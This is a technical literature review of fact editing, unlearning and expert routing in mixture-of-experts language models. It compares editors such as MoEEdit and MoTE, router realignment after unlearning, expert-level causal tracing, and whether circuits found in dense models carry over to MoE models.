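MoEEdit was tested on 1,000 edits in batches of 50, each applied to the already edited model. The main dataset, CounterFact, consists of false facts, such as that Bing Videos belongs to Google. Efficacy is the share of edited prompts for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and generalization is the same share for paraphrases. Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects, such as OneDrive, for which the true answer remains more probable than the false one.

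The table compares MoEEdit with four methods made for dense models. Plain fine-tuning trains the experts' final matrices on the new facts, and limited fine-tuning caps the size of the change. AdaLoRA trains small matrices that it adds to the existing weights. UnKE is an editor designed for facts in free text.

| Method | Qwen3: efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | GPT-OSS: efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
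|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 84.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 | 83.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 82.4 | 22.8 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 43.1 | 59.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 51.9 | 49.8 | 48.1 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 43.7 |
| UnKE | 89.3 | 82.9 | 48.2 | 78.0 | 44.4 | 73.9 |
| MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 |

In Qwen3, MoEEdit changed the model's answers for nearly all the facts and most of their paraphrases, and specificity fell by only 3.5 points. After plain fine-tuning, the model preferred the false answer for most of the related subjects. In GPT-OSS, MoEEdit's edits usually failed on paraphrases, and plain fine-tuning did better on them. Paraphrases may use different experts from the original prompts. The routing measurements can't test this, because they compare routing for the same prompt before and after the edit.

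The second dataset, ZsRE, uses a stricter test, which requires the target to be the model's most likely answer. MoEEdit reached an efficacy of 84.5 in Qwen3 and 81.7 in GPT-OSS, compared with 44.2 and 46.6 for the next best methods. Specificity in Qwen3 rose slightly, from 40.9 to 42.8. Cai and colleagues saw a similar rise in their own ZsRE tests and point out that this measure also counts answers that were wrong before the edit and happen to be right afterwards.

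MoEEdit did less well in another model. Cai and colleagues applied it to 2,000 CounterFact edits in LongCat-Flash-Lite, an MoE model that also looks up stored vectors for short word sequences. Efficacy was 99.1, but generalization was 67.1, and specificity fell from 86.8 to 63.5. Their own method, which changes only the stored vectors, reached 97.0 on generalization and kept specificity at 85.2.

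### How many experts change

Gu and colleagues measured routing similarity, which is the number of experts selected both before and after the edit divided by the number selected at either time. If an edit replaces x of the eight experts that Qwen3 selects, the two sets share 8 − x experts and contain 8 + x between them. With RS for routing similarity, it follows that

x = 8(1 − RS)/(1 + RS)

The table applies this conversion to the average of the three layer ranges, for the edited prompts in Qwen3.

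| Method | Layers 11–20 | Layers 21–30 | Layers 31–40 | Experts replaced, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 17% | 24% | 27% | 5.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 24% | 27% | 30% | 4.6 |
| UnKE | 52% | 44% | 45% | 2.9 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 47% | 51% | 54% | 2.6 |
| MoEEdit without projection | 74% | 73% | 74% | 1.2 |
| MoEEdit | 87% | 88% | 90% | 0.5 |

The last column is approximate because the published similarities are averages over many decisions. For example, if half the decisions replace no expert and the other half replace four, the average similarity is 67%, which converts to 1.6 experts, although the true average is 2. The conversion can underestimate the average number of replacements but not overestimate it.

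Even a thousand MoEEdit edits thus replace only about 0.5 experts per routing decision, compared with about 0.1 for rounding differences between two programs in this model. Gu and colleagues consider the change from editing negligible because small disturbances mostly affect experts with low gate weights. That is plausible for most tokens, but in the experiments with forced routes, the choice of experts mattered a good deal for a minority of them.

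The projection cuts the number of replaced experts by about half, or slightly more. It still changes routing on prompts it was meant to preserve. On 1,000 unedited CounterFact prompts, routing similarity was 87% to 90%, almost the same as on the edited ones. The other methods also rerouted both groups of prompts by similar amounts. The rerouting therefore seems to come more from a general disturbance to the edited layers than from the new facts.

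A runaway cascade would make routing similarity fall with depth. In these measurements, similarity rises for plain fine-tuning, limited fine-tuning, AdaLoRA and MoEEdit, stays level for MoEEdit without projection, and falls only for UnKE. Most of the disruption must therefore happen in the few layers just after the edit, and it doesn't keep growing after that.

### Stable routes and good edits

MoEEdit has the most stable routes and the best edits, but its projection could explain both. The projection keeps the experts' outputs unchanged for preserved prompts. This protects the model's answers directly, through the residual stream, and would do so even if the routes could not change. The projection doesn't use the routers' vectors E. It applies AlphaEdit's constraint to each expert separately, and AlphaEdit was useful in dense models, which have no routes to protect.

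The comparison with other methods can't distinguish between the two explanations. Plain fine-tuning had no penalty for changing preserved text, so we would expect it to damage both routes and outputs. Both kinds of fine-tuning also changed different layers of Qwen3 in the two tests, layer 30 in the quality test and layer 7 in the routing test. The most informative comparison would be between MoEEdit with and without its projection, but Gu and colleagues report only the routes for both versions, and report the quality of the edits just for the full version.

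A second editor supplies part of what is missing. Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, wanted a faster method. They first show that the huge matrix is avoidable. If the columns of Ψ contain each fact's keys, stacked across experts and multiplied by their gate weights, then the solution without a projection is exactly

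Δ = R(ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹Ψᵀ

The matrix to invert has one row per fact, so a batch of 50 facts needs a 50 × 50 matrix however many experts there are. Doing the inversion only at the last edited layer and reusing the result in earlier ones gave a generalization score of 69.7 in Qwen3, compared with 86.5 for MoEEdit.

The MoTE paper attributes the shortfall to treating the experts as unrelated. MoTE instead stacks the experts' final matrices into a three-dimensional array indexed by expert, output and input. A Tucker decomposition approximates such an array with a small core array and one matrix for each dimension. MoTE derives these three matrices from the original weights and solves only for the core, so each expert's update is a different mixture of a few shared patterns. It then applies the same kind of projection as MoEEdit but, unlike MoEEdit, can change experts that none of the edited prompts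 used. Once the target values were known, MoTE made 1,000 edits to Qwen3 in 77 seconds, compared with 477 for MoEEdit.

The table shows Maksimov and colleagues' results on CounterFact. Routing similarity is for edited prompts, averaged over the three layer ranges. For MoEEdit in Qwen3, the routing figures are identical to Gu and colleagues', but the quality scores come from a new run.

| Model | Editor | Routing similarity | Experts replaced | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
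|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit | 88% | 0.5 of 8 | 97.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoTE | 68% | 1.5 of 8 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoEEdit | 78% | 0.5 of 4 | 96.9 | 38.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoTE | 72% | 0.7 of 4 | 94.6 | 37.6 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoEEdit | 80% | 0.9 of 8 | 93.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoTE | 74% | 1.2 of 8 | 89.2 | 68.4 | 75.3 |

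MoTE reroutes more than MoEEdit and usually edits slightly worse, as one would expect if rerouting did harm, but the loss in edit quality doesn't grow consistently with the amount of rerouting. The largest gap in routing similarity, 20 points in Qwen3, comes with a loss of 4 points in generalization, while a gap of 6 points in Qwen3.6 comes with a loss of 10. In GPT-OSS, the editor with less stable routes has better specificity. In Qwen3, MoTE's edits can succeed even though they replace about three times as many experts as MoEEdit's, and its routing similarity is lower than that of MoEEdit without the projection.

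Maksimov and colleagues then removed the projection from MoTE. Efficacy, generalization and specificity were all between 48 and 52 in all three models, which is what a model would score by choosing between the two answers at random. The projection is therefore essential to this editor. They didn't report routes for the version without it, so the result doesn't show whether the projection works by protecting routes or outputs.

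### Unlearning and realigned routers

Unlearning provides better evidence that routing matters. In unlearning, researchers train a model to lose some knowledge, such as hazardous or copyrighted material, and keep the rest. *SEUF* (2024) reported that unlearning shifts expert selection away from the experts that held the targeted knowledge. This happened even when the routers' weights were fixed, because their inputs still changed.

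Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, tested what happens when only the routers are put right. One of their methods first runs ordinary unlearning on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Afterwards, it adjusts each router so that, on text the model should still handle, the scores computed from the new inputs match the original scores. With Θ for the original router's matrix, Θ̃ for the matrix after unlearning, and X and X̃ for the router's inputs before and after, the correction Δ solves

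(Θ̃ + Δ)X̃ = ΘX

as closely as possible. It doesn't touch the experts.

One version freezes the routers' weights during training. Another constrains the routers at every step. It holds an expert's score constant on inputs for which the router originally selected that expert. On other inputs, it lets the score rise only as long as the expert stays outside the selected set. This constraint accounts for top-k selection, unlike the softmax formula behind MoEEdit. The table compares the versions for one unlearning objective. Retained accuracy is the score on a general knowledge test, on which the original model scores about 70%. Accuracy on the forgotten material was close to chance in every version.

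| Treatment of the routers | Routing similarity | Experts replaced, out of 8 | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 3.2 | 35% |
| Weights frozen | 57% | 2.2 | 32% |
| Constrained during training | 96% | 0.2 | 65% |
| Realigned after training | 99% | 0.04 | 66% |

Realigning the routers recovered 31 of the 35 points that unlearning had removed. With three other objectives, it raised retained accuracy from 32% to 55%, from 35% to 59% and from 48% to 59%. Most of the lost ability was therefore still in the experts, and the model performed worse largely because tokens no longer reached the right ones. This qualifies an explanation in *SEUF*, which attributes the loss mainly to excessive unlearning in experts that wrongly received the targeted text. Correcting the routers could not have repaired so much if that damage to the weights were the main cause.

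The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the routes. Zhu and colleagues trained each version until it had forgotten roughly the same amount, so the experts in the realigned model may have had a different amount of training. Their correction restores the gate weights as well as the choice of experts. Ordinary unlearning also changes the routers' weights, which fact editors leave unchanged. The run with frozen routers is closer to fact editing in this respect, but Zhu and colleagues report no realigned version of it.

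Routing similarity also fails to predict retained accuracy in some of their runs. Freezing the routers made routes more stable but lowered accuracy. With a soft penalty on router changes, updating only the single most relevant expert gave a similarity of 89% and an accuracy of 58%, while updating all the active experts gave 88% and 47%. The average number of replaced experts can't explain that 11-point difference in accuracy. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) suggests one possible explanation. Training on retained text corrects an expert less when that text is rarely routed to it, which leaves the expert less protected.

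Zhu and colleagues also restored the original routes in unlearned models and tested them on questions from the material to be forgotten whose routes had shifted. After ordinary unlearning, the models recovered part of the supposedly deleted knowledge, so some of the apparent forgetting was due to the change of route. Models trained with the constraint recovered much less.

### Replaying the old routes after a fact edit

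Replaying recorded routes, as in the experiments on rounding errors, would also show whether rerouting causes the loss of specificity in fact editing. A researcher would record the original model's routes for every test prompt, then run the edited model once with free routing and once with the recorded routes. Doing this for MoEEdit with and without its projection would give four sets of scores. If the recorded routes restore the specificity that the unprojected version loses, rerouting causes the loss. If specificity stays low, the changed expert outputs cause it, and the projection would be just as useful in a dense model. Running the original model with the edited model's routes would show how much harm the new routes do on their own.

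Another test would use the routers' vectors to update one layer while avoiding only the directions that affect the next router's choice. These directions span at most 127 of the 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3's residual stream. This would stabilise that router, apart from changes that arrive through attention, but the edit could still disturb everything else. If stable routing is what makes edits specific, such an edit should be nearly as specific as one with MoEEdit's much broader projection.

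Replaying the old routes might also break the edit. The search for the target value v* runs the whole model, so later routers can select new experts as v* changes. The gradient doesn't reflect a switch in experts until after it happens, but gradient descent can then settle on a value that works only with the new experts. If efficacy fell under the old routes, the new fact itself would depend on rerouting, and an editor that suppressed every route change would remove part of what makes the edit work.

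## Evidence from tracing a prediction to single experts

Fact editors often use causal tracing to choose which layer to change. In an MoE model, researchers would also like to trace a prediction to a single expert that they could edit or remove. Lu and colleagues found such an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B but not in Mixtral-8x7B. Because they kept routing fixed at the traced layer, their results show what an expert contributed to a particular run but don't show how the model would behave without it.

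### Causal tracing

Causal tracing uses three runs of the same prompt, such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in".

1. In the clean run, the researcher records the model's activations and measures the right answer's advantage. This is the logit of "Virginia" minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, such as "Milan".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("Virginia State Route 33"), which reduces the advantage.
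3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher replaces one activation with its value from the clean run.

The rescue is the advantage in the restored run minus the advantage in the corrupted run. A positive rescue means the restored component carries information that shifts the model toward the right answer.

Lu and colleagues took their facts from CounterFact. They kept a fact if both answers were single tokens, the clean advantage was at least 1 logit, and the noise reduced it by at least 0.5. This gave 256 facts for each model. They used 128 of them (the discovery set) to choose a layer and an expert, and the other 128 (the validation set) to test the choice.

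They first restored the output of one MoE layer at a time, only at the last token of the prompt. They used the discovery facts to select layer 44 in Qwen3 and layer 19 in Mixtral. On the validation facts, Qwen3's layer 44 had a rescue of 0.901 logits, compared with 0.592 for the next best layer. Mixtral's layer 19 had a rescue of 0.457, slightly below layer 21's 0.496, so Mixtral's effect is spread over several middle layers.

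These rescues are small compared with the damage. The noise cut Qwen3's advantage by 5.7 logits on average, which divides the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 300. Restoring layer 44 recovered 16% of that loss and multiplied the odds by 2.5.

### From a layer to an expert

Restoring an MoE layer replaces the combined output of all its active experts. Any recovery in the prediction could come from one expert, from small contributions by all of them, or from large contributions that partly cancel. The noise can also change which experts the router selects, so the restored output may include experts that were inactive in the corrupted run. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes the same limit for pairs of prompts. A whole MoE layer adds its output to the residual stream just as a dense layer does, but comparing gates inside the layer fails when the two prompts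 use different experts.

To separate the experts, Lu and colleagues computed each expert's contribution c_e, which is its gate weight times its output. They then added the difference

δ_e = c_e(clean) − c_e(corrupted)

to the layer's output in the corrupted run. If the router did not select an expert in one of the runs, its contribution to that run is zero. Each run keeps its own route and gate weights.

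This patch restores an expert's gate weight and output together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Separating them requires choosing a baseline. Caruzzo and colleagues compared runs with and without a worked example in the prompt, and they could calculate the routing term by applying the change in gate weights to the experts' outputs from either run. The two versions of the term had nearly the same length, but the difference between them was typically 36% to 65% as long as the term.

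### One expert in Qwen3, a pair in Mixtral

Lu and colleagues considered only experts that ran for at least half of the discovery facts and picked the one with the highest average rescue. The controls were other experts that ran at the same layer for the same fact.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected layer | 44 | 19 |
| Rescue from the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Selected expert | 69 | 6 |
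| Rescue from the selected expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Average rescue from the controls | 0.06 | 0.27 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 accounts for about half of the layer's rescue and does far better than its controls. Part of its advantage comes from making larger changes. Its rescue was 0.459 higher than that of the active expert with the closest gate weight, but only 0.188 higher when both patches had the same length. A patch taken from a different fact had a rescue of −0.032, so the content of expert 69's output depends on the fact. All 25 combinations of data split and selection threshold led to the choice of expert 69.

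This expert's contribution is partial. It was the most effective active expert for only 53 of the 115 facts on which the experts could be ranked. Its average rescue was above 1.2 for facts about work locations and administrative regions, but close to zero for genres and playing positions, with only five to seven facts in each group. Across all the facts, it raised the right answer's probability in 67% of cases, but never made that answer the model's top prediction. It recovered about 8% of the advantage lost to noise, nearly the same share at all four noise levels tested.

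In Mixtral, expert 6 did worse than its controls, mostly because it was inactive in the clean run for 45 of the 128 facts. On the other 83, it trailed the other active expert by only 0.08. The selection rule also left at most four of the eight experts as candidates, because a candidate had to be active for at least 64 facts and only two experts are active for each of the 128 facts in the discovery set.

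Restoring both experts from Mixtral's clean run gave a rescue of 0.461, about the same as restoring the whole layer. This largely follows from arithmetic, since those two experts produced the layer's clean output. Lu and colleagues also compared the pair with random pairs from all eight experts, and its rescue was 0.303 higher. But an expert that was active in neither the clean nor the noisy run has a patch of zero, which makes random pairs easy to beat. A stricter test, possible only for the 70 facts where noise had changed the route, used only experts that were active in at least one of the two runs. The clean pair's rescue was 0.176 higher than that of the average alternative. This result supports treating the routed pair as a unit, but doesn't show that the two experts interact.

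### Two models and one prompt format

Qwen3 selects 8 of 128 small experts, while Mixtral selects 2 of 8 large ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that smaller experts may have narrower roles, but only as a hypothesis, because the two models also differ in training data, tokenizer and the facts that passed the filters. In a larger test with looser filters, Qwen3's expert 69 again did better than its controls. The deficit of Mixtral's expert 6 shrank to 0.124, with a confidence interval that included zero. The evidence that expert 6 is no better than its partner is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is worse.

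Every prompt was a statement that stopped just before a one-token answer. In the clean run, Expert 69 ran for 116 of the 128 validation facts, or 91%, while an average expert in Qwen3 runs for 6% of tokens. The router may therefore be selecting it because of the form of the prompt, and the requirement to run for at least half the facts favours experts selected for that reason. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) distinguishes routes tied to the form of a text, such as the colon in a clock time, from routes tied to a concept, such as religion. Forcing a form-related route changed the model's generated text. Forcing a concept-related route made related next tokens more likely but left the generated text largely unchanged.

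Expert 69 might therefore matter less for questions, longer answers or other languages. The experiment also restores only the last token at one layer, so it doesn't trace the path from the subject to the answer.

### Fixed and free routing

A researcher can hold the routers' choices fixed or let them change, separately at the patched layer and at later layers, which gives four effects to measure. Suppose that expert B contributes 0.5 to the right answer's advantage, and that C, the router's next choice, would contribute 0.4. Removing B without a replacement also changes which expert is used in a later layer, which lowers the advantage by another 0.3, but replacing B with C doesn't cause this change.

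| Patched layer | Later layers | What removing B measures | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | B's contribution along the original route | 0.5 |
| Fixed | Free | B's contribution, plus the effect of later flips | 0.8 |
| Free | Fixed | The difference between B and C along the original later route | 0.1 |
| Free | Free | The effect of deleting B from the running model | 0.1 |

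Free routing at every layer predicts the effect of a real edit, because all the routers run freely when people use the model. Fixing the routing at only the patched layer also gives the correct result in one case, when the edit is to one layer and changes only B's weights, as a fact edit does. The routes in that layer then stay the same anyway. Fixing the routing in later layers can still give the wrong result.

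Lu and colleagues fixed the routes at the patched layer and do not describe freezing any later router, so their rescues correspond to the second row. The rescues estimate the effect of correcting expert 69's output at the last token, not the effect of deleting expert 69, which would lead the router to select the ninth-ranked expert as well. Later routing changes also had less opportunity to affect the result in Qwen3, where only three or four layers follow layer 44, than in Mixtral, where about a dozen follow layer 19.

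Even with free routing, an activation patch differs from a weight edit because changing an expert's weights affects every token that uses the expert, not just the last one. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that activation patching finds where information takes effect during a run, and uses a separate method to find the weights that supply it. In Qwen3, MoEEdit changed facts by editing layers 3 to 7, far from layer 44.

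### How much later routes matter

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between fixed and free routing at later layers. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which both select eight experts per layer. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in each of two or three layers. They measured the resulting change in the logit gap between the reference answer and the strongest alternative.

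The experiment tested 32 such edits on each of 24 questions. Each edit ran once with free routing at the later layers and once with those layers fixed to their original experts, whose gate weights could still change.

| Measure | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the selected experts in a later layer | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Average size of the effect, free routing | 0.108 | 0.401 |
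| Average size of the effect, fixed routing | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| Average difference between the two effects of the same edit | 0.058 | 0.123 |
| Error of a derivative-based prediction, free routing | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Error of a derivative-based prediction, fixed routing | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

Fixing the later routes hardly changes the average size of an edit's effect, but it substantially changes the effects of individual edits. With and without fixed routes, the effect of the same edit differs by 54% of the average effect in Qwen3.6 and 31% in Gemma4. An experiment with fixed routing can therefore get the average effect size about right but misjudge the effect of a particular expert.

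The prediction in the last two rows uses first and second derivatives at five points between the original and the edited computation, following Zhang and Wang's correction to attribution patching. It is almost exact when routing is held fixed, so for edits of this size it accounts well for the smooth curvature from gates, attention and normalisation. Nearly all of the error comes from changes in which experts the router selects.

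Using 20 points instead of five barely reduced the error under free routing. If f(t) is the logit gap when a share t of the edit is in place, then

f(1) − f(0) = ∫ f′(t) dt + the sum of the jumps

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. More derivatives give a better estimate of the integral but never include the jumps.

The measured effects of single replacements don't reliably add up to the effect of a combined edit either. Predicting combined edits by summing these effects gave average errors of 0.048 in Qwen3.6 and 0.091 in Gemma4, even though each measurement already included the later flips that its replacement caused. Separate expert contributions are therefore not enough to predict an edit that changes several experts.

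Xu and colleagues built a predictor that estimates the effect of later flips from expert outputs in the unedited run, including the outputs of experts that weren't selected. It reduced the error on these edits by 45% in Qwen3.6 and 41% in Gemma4. For now, though, running the edited model is faster and more accurate. The predictor took about 112 seconds per question in Qwen3.6, while running all 32 edits took 2.3 seconds. The main experiments used 32-bit numbers, and in earlier tests with BF16 the predictor reduced the error by only 6% and 14%.

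### What causes a routing decision

Since later routes affect the result of an edit, it helps to know which components they depend on. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, traced router scores back to their sources. A router reads the normalised residual stream, so expert n's score is a sum with one part for each component c of the stream, such as an earlier attention or MoE output:

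s_n = Σ e_n · ĉ

where ĉ is the component after the same normalisation. Each attention output splits further into heads, and each MoE output into experts. Since only differences between scores affect selection, they measured a component's influence by the variance of its parts across experts.

The analysis covered OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. After the first few layers, earlier MoE layers usually influenced routing more than attention did. A few experts affected routing many layers later. In Qwen3, expert 92 of layer 2, one of the model's three super experts, strongly influenced routers throughout the later layers. The super expert in layer 1 mainly affected the next layer.

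A component's variance shows only how much it could affect the ranking of experts. To measure the actual effect, Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the part that each layer-1 expert in OLMoE adds to the router scores in layers 5, 10 and 15. Removing expert 9's part changed the ranking of the selected experts far more than removing any other expert's. Variance predicted these changes fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.71.

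Setting expert 9's output to zero also removed the strong influence that expert 14 in layer 4 has on later routers. The researchers conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14, and that the two need each other to influence later layers strongly. Fixing the route at layer 4 would have hidden part of this chain.

Attention heads can also influence routing. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave OLMoE prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The heads that help predict "Mary" contributed more to the last router's scores than heads with no clear role in the task. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) suppressed one head in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE. This cut the average gate probability of the top four experts by 54%. It also cut mean reciprocal rank, a score based on how highly the model ranks the right answer, by 29%.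 Forcing one expert in layer 20 to run recovered about half of this loss, bringing the score back to 85% of its original value.

This is suggestive, but they report no comparison with other heads, so suppressing any head might have a similar effect. One path they describe also runs from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21, although information in a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones.

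Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split the residual stream into a part that a layer's router can read and a part that it can't, because that part is orthogonal to all the router's expert vectors. They trained classifiers on each part in six MoE models. The readable part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time but the next layer's only about 35%. The unreadable part predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time, so an edit that doesn't affect one router may still change the next router's choice. But the unreadable part also predicted the current layer's top expert about 67% of the time, even though it can't affect that choice, so the classifiers' accuracy is weak evidence about what causes the next choice.

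A routing decision also doesn't have to reflect a single topic. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predict when each expert runs, and grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random assignment would give 16.6, and an expert with one specialty would give 1. If expert 69 in Qwen3 is similar, it also runs on text unrelated to the facts in the tracing experiment, and editing its weights could change the model's behaviour on that text too.

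## Why a circuit found in a dense model may not carry over

Researchers found the best-known circuits in dense models. One in GPT-2, for example, supplies "Mary" as the next word in the earlier prompt about Mary and John at the store. Applying such a finding to an MoE model relies on four assumptions:

1. The same weights process every token.
2. A component plays one role in all the texts that the claim covers.
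3. Small edits have roughly additive effects.
4. Ablating a component leaves the other paths as they were.

Only the first is strictly true of dense models. The other three are approximations even in dense models, so a fair test measures how much less accurate they become in a model with routers.

### How far the assumptions hold in dense models

Knowing where a dense model computes something is often little help in deciding where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced facts in GPT-J, a dense model with 6 billion parameters, and then edited the same facts at different layers. The choice of layer explained most of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the size of the tracing effect at that layer explained almost no more. They also tried versions of the editing task that resemble tracing more closely, but the tracing effect was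 clearly related to edit success in only one of them, where the layer was still the better predictor. An edit can succeed away from the traced layer because all layers write to the same residual stream, so one layer can supply a new answer even if another supplied the old one.

Later work disagrees about what follows from this. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2024) found that optimised edits to randomly chosen attention heads could work about as well as edits to heads chosen by a localization method. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the right component. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the method of localization matters. They edited the MLPs that look up a fact, instead of the components that most affect the output, and their edits held up better when the question's format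 changed.

Ablation also has side effects in dense models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when an attention layer is ablated, later layers often make up for part of the loss, which is known as self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same effect for single heads in several model families, but the repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head's output can shorten the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains, which can restore up to 30% of the head's direct effect.

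In an MoE model with linear router scores, this rescaling can't cause a route flip by itself, because it multiplies every expert's score by the same factor. It does change the gate weights, because the softmax depends on the differences between scores.

### What a router adds

In an MoE model, all tokens use the same attention weights and any shared experts, but the routed experts can differ between tokens, even for the same word in different contexts. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) compared the word "apple" in an everyday context and a programming context. The two uses activated largely the same experts in GPT-OSS-20B's first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. A circuit found with one set of prompts may therefore contain experts that don't run on another set.

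Some of a circuit's experts can also fail to run on some of the prompts that researchers used to find it. Suppose a circuit depends on five experts, each running on 90% of the prompts. If the router selects them independently, all five run on only 59%. Averaging over all the prompts can hide this, because an expert that is essential on a tenth of the prompts gets a low average score.

Routing also adds a way for edits to interact. In the four-expert layer with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, suppose two edits each lower B's score by 0.06, and the experts' outputs are unit vectors at right angles. Either edit alone leaves A and B running and moves the layer's output by about 0.016. Together they push B below C, so C runs instead of B and the output moves by 0.37, about 11 times the sum of the separate effects. Gated MLPs also make edits interact, but gradually.

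Self-repair is also harder to study in an MoE model. In a dense model, the components that compensate for an ablation were already running, so a researcher can compare their activations before and after it. In an MoE model, the compensation can come from an expert that didn't run before the ablation, so there is no earlier activation to compare.

Corrupted inputs may make this worse. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens of ordinary texts and found that routers assigned a lower probability than usual to the top-ranked expert. Circuit experiments often add noise or replace activations, which may also lead a router to select experts it would not select for normal text.

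### Direct comparisons of dense and MoE models

Li and colleagues, whose suppression of an attention head in Qwen1.5-MoE was described earlier, made the broadest comparison, testing three dense and three MoE models on factual prompts. They scored each neuron by adding its output to the residual stream just before the MLP and measuring the rise in the log probability of the right answer. For neurons in experts, they first multiplied the output by the expert's gate weight. The table gives the total gain from MLPs or experts and the average position of the layer with the largest gain.

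| Model | Type | Layers | Total gain | Gain per layer | Peak, as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Dense | 32 | 5.16 | 0.161 | 78% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Dense | 32 | 6.49 | 0.203 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | Dense | 32 | 6.74 | 0.211 | 83% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | MoE | 24 | 7.36 | 0.307 | 85% |
| OLMoE | MoE | 16 | 4.98 | 0.311 | 85% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | MoE | 32 | 6.79 | 0.212 | 83% |

Li and colleagues conclude that MoE models are more efficient per layer and concentrate knowledge processing earlier in the network. The first conclusion mostly reflects the number of layers. OLMoE has the lowest total gain of the six models, but its gain per layer is the highest because it has only 16 layers. The second conclusion depends largely on Qwen1.5-7B's published peak at 90.2% of its depth, but the model's average peak, layer 27.08 of 32, is at 85%. Using 85%, five of the six models peak at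 nearly the same relative depth.

Mistral and Mixtral have almost identical profiles, and both peak sharply at layer 28. Li and colleagues suggest that this may come from how the developers initialised the models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also think Mixtral probably began as a copy of a dense model. The match gives some hope that findings will transfer between the two, but the profiles show only totals for whole layers, and two layers can raise the probability of an answer by the same amount using different neurons. The score also covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so it misses any effect through later layers and their routers.

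To test which experts matter, Li and colleagues located the 100 most important neurons for each type of fact and blocked the ten experts that contained the most of those neurons. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer before and after the blocking.

| Type of fact | Qwen1.5-MoE, intact | Ten experts blocked | OLMoE, intact | Ten experts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
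| Capital of a country | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Language of a country | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Category of an object | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

OLMoE lost more than Qwen1.5-MoE on four of the five types. Li and colleagues attribute this to OLMoE having fewer layers and no shared experts, but Qwen1.5-MoE lost more on capitals, and the two models differ in many other ways. The variation within each model bears most directly on circuits. Blocking the most important expert for capitals left OLMoE's score at 1.00, while blocking five lowered it to 0.76, so a researcher who removed only the first expert would have concluded that that expert did nothing.

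### No matched test of the same circuit

No published work appears to have tested a circuit from a dense model in a matched MoE model. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares dense and MoE models during training, but it also measures how much individual neurons raise the probability of an answer. The work on router scores in OLMoE used the "Mary and John" prompts to find which heads influence routing, not to test whether the GPT-2 circuit recurs.

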